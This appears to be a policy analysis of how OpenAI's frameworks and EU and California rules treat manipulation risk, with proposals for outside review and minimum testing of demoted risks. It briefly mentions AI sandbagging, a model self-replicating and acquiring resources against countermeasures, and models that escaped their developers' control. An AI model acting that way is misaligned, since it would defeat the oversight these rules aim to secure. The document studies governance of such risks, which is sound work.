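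### OpenAI's framework for the regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework that the European code requires. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore has two lists of risks, and manipulation is only on the one in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

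In the new document, OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. This is narrower than the code's definition, which also covers beliefs and mentions high-stakes decision-makers. In April 2025, OpenAI left persuasion out because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. For legal purposes, the company now treats election interference as a systemic risk even if it would not cause thousands of deaths.

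| Step | What the code requires for manipulation | What OpenAI's framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and severity | An estimate | No estimate yet, though OpenAI makes one for the other three risks |
| Capability tiers | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | None, though each of the other three risks has three |
| Tests before release | State-of-the-art evaluations | No specific test; OpenAI believes monitoring may be better |
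| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exemptions | OpenAI "may" seek outside input on any of the four risks |

OpenAI gives two reasons for treating manipulation differently. It calls the area "nascent" and its own approach "exploratory". It also argues that measures such as monitoring a released model will often work better against manipulation than testing the model beforehand. Its main example is influence operations.

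The argument about monitoring is partly right, since OpenAI's investigations have caught things its persuasion tests could not, but the code requires tests as well as monitoring. The newness of the field doesn't explain the missing tiers either. OpenAI wrote three loss-of-control tiers even though it calls most of them exploratory, and Google DeepMind ran an experiment with human participants even though it called its manipulation threshold exploratory.

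The public text is only a summary, and the fuller version that the AI Office gets may contain a tier for manipulation. OpenAI writes in the summary that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although it prints no tier. However, it also writes that it is in the early stages of developing a way to assess the risk and currently estimates likelihood and severity only for the other three risks. These statements describe OpenAI's practice, so the fuller version probably doesn't contradict them.

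The code also gives signatories some latitude. Their assessments should be proportionate to the risk, and the state of the art may be modest in a young field. They can express an estimate in words, such as "moderate", instead of a percentage, which makes it harder to justify having no estimate. OpenAI has done this before, when it rated four models Medium for persuasion under its old framework.

As published, the *Frontier Governance Framework* defines manipulation and provides for monitoring it, but does not restore the safeguards against persuasion that OpenAI dropped in April 2025: a test before release, a threshold that could block the release, and a promise of an independent audit. A signatory that did only what this document describes would fall short of the code on manipulation. However, OpenAI may be running tests that it has not described, and only the AI Office can decide whether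 the company complies with the AI Act.

The document treats the other demoted risks unevenly. The code counts self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, and OpenAI's highest tier for that risk gives the example of a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". That is close to the threshold OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework. Nuclear and radiological weapons are in the CBRN category, but the two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI repeats that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Secrecy is a weak reason not to test at all, because the code's examples of suitable methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", meaning tests that stand in for secret ones.

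### California's thirty-day rule

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines catastrophic risk as a model's potential to contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with CBRN weapons, a model escaping human control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

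These figures are far below those in the Preparedness Framework, but the definition still excludes most manipulation. A campaign that swung an election would cause no deaths or property damage, and it would work through thousands of separate conversations. The definition also excludes a propagandist who directs a model. Fraud is closer to meeting the definition, because theft and extortion are among the listed crimes, but the model would have to run the fraud itself and the losses would have to count as one incident.

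If a developer makes a material change to any part of its framework, whatever risk that part covers, the law requires it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI has adopted this procedure for its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It also presents material updates to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU.

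This rule would have changed little in April 2025. OpenAI published its new Preparedness Framework immediately, listed the removal of persuasion in an appendix and gave reasons for it. The rule might have required OpenAI to explain changes that the appendix left out, above all the replacement of independent audits with a conditional clause on third-party evaluation. It might also have led OpenAI to explain more fully why persuasion could not cause severe harm, although a few sentences could well have been enough. OpenAI could also have waited until four weeks after the launch of o3 to publish the explanation.

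The rule would probably have made more difference at Google DeepMind, which dropped its autonomy domain in February 2025, apparently without explaining why at the time. Even a short justification would have told outsiders whether the company thought the risk had shrunk, become part of another category or was too hard to measure.

OpenAI's two frameworks may create a gap in the 30-day rule. The company has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's law. Removing another Tracked Category from the Preparedness Framework would presumably trigger the rule only if the change also affected the designated document. A regulator might disagree, since OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices.

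The European code is stricter about changes. Every update needs a changelog that explains how and why the company changed its framework, and the company must send the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. More importantly, a signatory cannot remove manipulation from its European framework and still follow the code. It would have to leave the code or persuade the Commission to revise it.

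### Outside review before a risk is dropped

Neither the code nor California's law requires an outsider to examine a company's reasons before the company drops a risk from its list. Many proposals for outside assessment would examine models or particular uses instead. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, surveys several, including private organisations that certify models against specific claims, a single independent testing body, government approval before release, and assessors embedded in companies.

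Miranda Bogen, who criticised OpenAI's revision in 2025, is one of the paper's three authors. They warn that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks or protect companies more than people. They cite a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools as an example. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do. A certifier who only checks a company's claims would have a similar problem with persuasion, because a company that has dropped the risk has no reason to make claims about it.

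If OpenAI had been required to show its draft revision to outside reviewers in March 2025, the reviewers would have had the published scores for four models and could have asked for the unpublished data. They could also have asked which of the five criteria persuasion failed, why the company's view of its severity had changed since 2023, and why persuasion did not at least become a Research Category. OpenAI has never answered these questions in detail.

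The reviewers might still have agreed with OpenAI, which had a respectable case for a narrow list that some outside experts accepted. But the reviewers would probably have pressed OpenAI to give manipulation research status, which would have required little of the company and preserved some commitment to study the risk.

Such a review would cost less than testing a model, because a few specialists could do it in weeks without access to anything dangerous. Finding those specialists would be harder, because they would need to understand both political persuasion and catastrophic risk, and few evaluators work on both. The terms of the review could follow Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

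A veto would go too far, because companies that needed permission to remove a risk would hesitate to add one whose importance was uncertain. OpenAI, for example, might not have included sandbagging on its list in 2025. A published opinion would avoid most of this problem while still discouraging weak arguments. The requirement could also apply only to removals and demotions, so that companies could add risks without delay.

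Martino Lena's less demanding proposal is a public taxonomy of the choices behind companies' safety claims. Companies would have to disclose decisions such as what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing, but they could still decide as they liked. An entry on persuasion might have shown that OpenAI stopped using human participants before it dropped the category. A taxonomy would need less expertise than a review, but nobody would be responsible for challenging a bad answer.

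### A minimum of testing after demotion

A law could also let a company demote a risk but require it to keep running a small, fixed test for it. For persuasion, this could be one experiment with human participants for each flagship model, using the same questions and a control group every time. The experiment should measure an action as well as an opinion. Participants' wages would be a trivial cost for a company that trains frontier models.

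OpenAI's last published persuasion scores date from February 2025 and come from two games played between models. A required minimum test would give it a continuous series of results from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it could use to check whether its forecast about persuasion was right. The test would also break the feedback loop that can keep a dropped risk off the list.

The strongest objection to this is that a safety team that has to repeat tests it considers unimportant has less time to work on pathogens and cyberattacks. A long list of compulsory tests could also end up being completed only for compliance. But an outside contractor could run the persuasion study with little help from OpenAI's staff, and repeating the nuclear question sets from o1's system card would also take little work. A realistic test of self-replication would take much more work from engineers whom the company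 also needs for cybersecurity, so a uniform minimum for all demoted risks would be a mistake.

Testing models for persuasion would achieve little if the scores had no consequences. OpenAI could follow the example of Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint for autonomy, which required the company to review its list of thresholds once a model reached it. OpenAI could promise to reconsider whether to restore the persuasion category if, for example, a model beat expert humans at persuasion while writing at their speed. It would remain free to leave the category out, and the test could lapse after several years without a notable increase in scores.

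### Testers who choose their own subjects

Outside testers could also decide for themselves which risks to examine. METR does something close to this in OpenAI's embedded pilot, where it sets its own priorities within one training run. The audits of companies' safety practices that Brundage and colleagues call for could also cover which risks a company lists. Hungary has gone further by proposing to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, as Martino Lena notes.

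Letting outside testers choose what to test would probably not have been enough to produce a persuasion test, because METR and Apollo Research would sensibly have used their limited access for their own specialities. The pool of testers would have to include people who already run persuasion experiments, and someone would have to pay them and protect the unreleased model from leaks.

The code's rules on access to released models come closest to this arrangement, because researchers can apply under published criteria. Companies still choose the evaluators for tests before release, but the Commission could itself appoint persuasion researchers to evaluate a model, whether or not OpenAI has a tier for manipulation. The Commission has 36 people in its evaluation unit and two investigations into models that escaped their developers' control, so it would probably have to take staff off those investigations.
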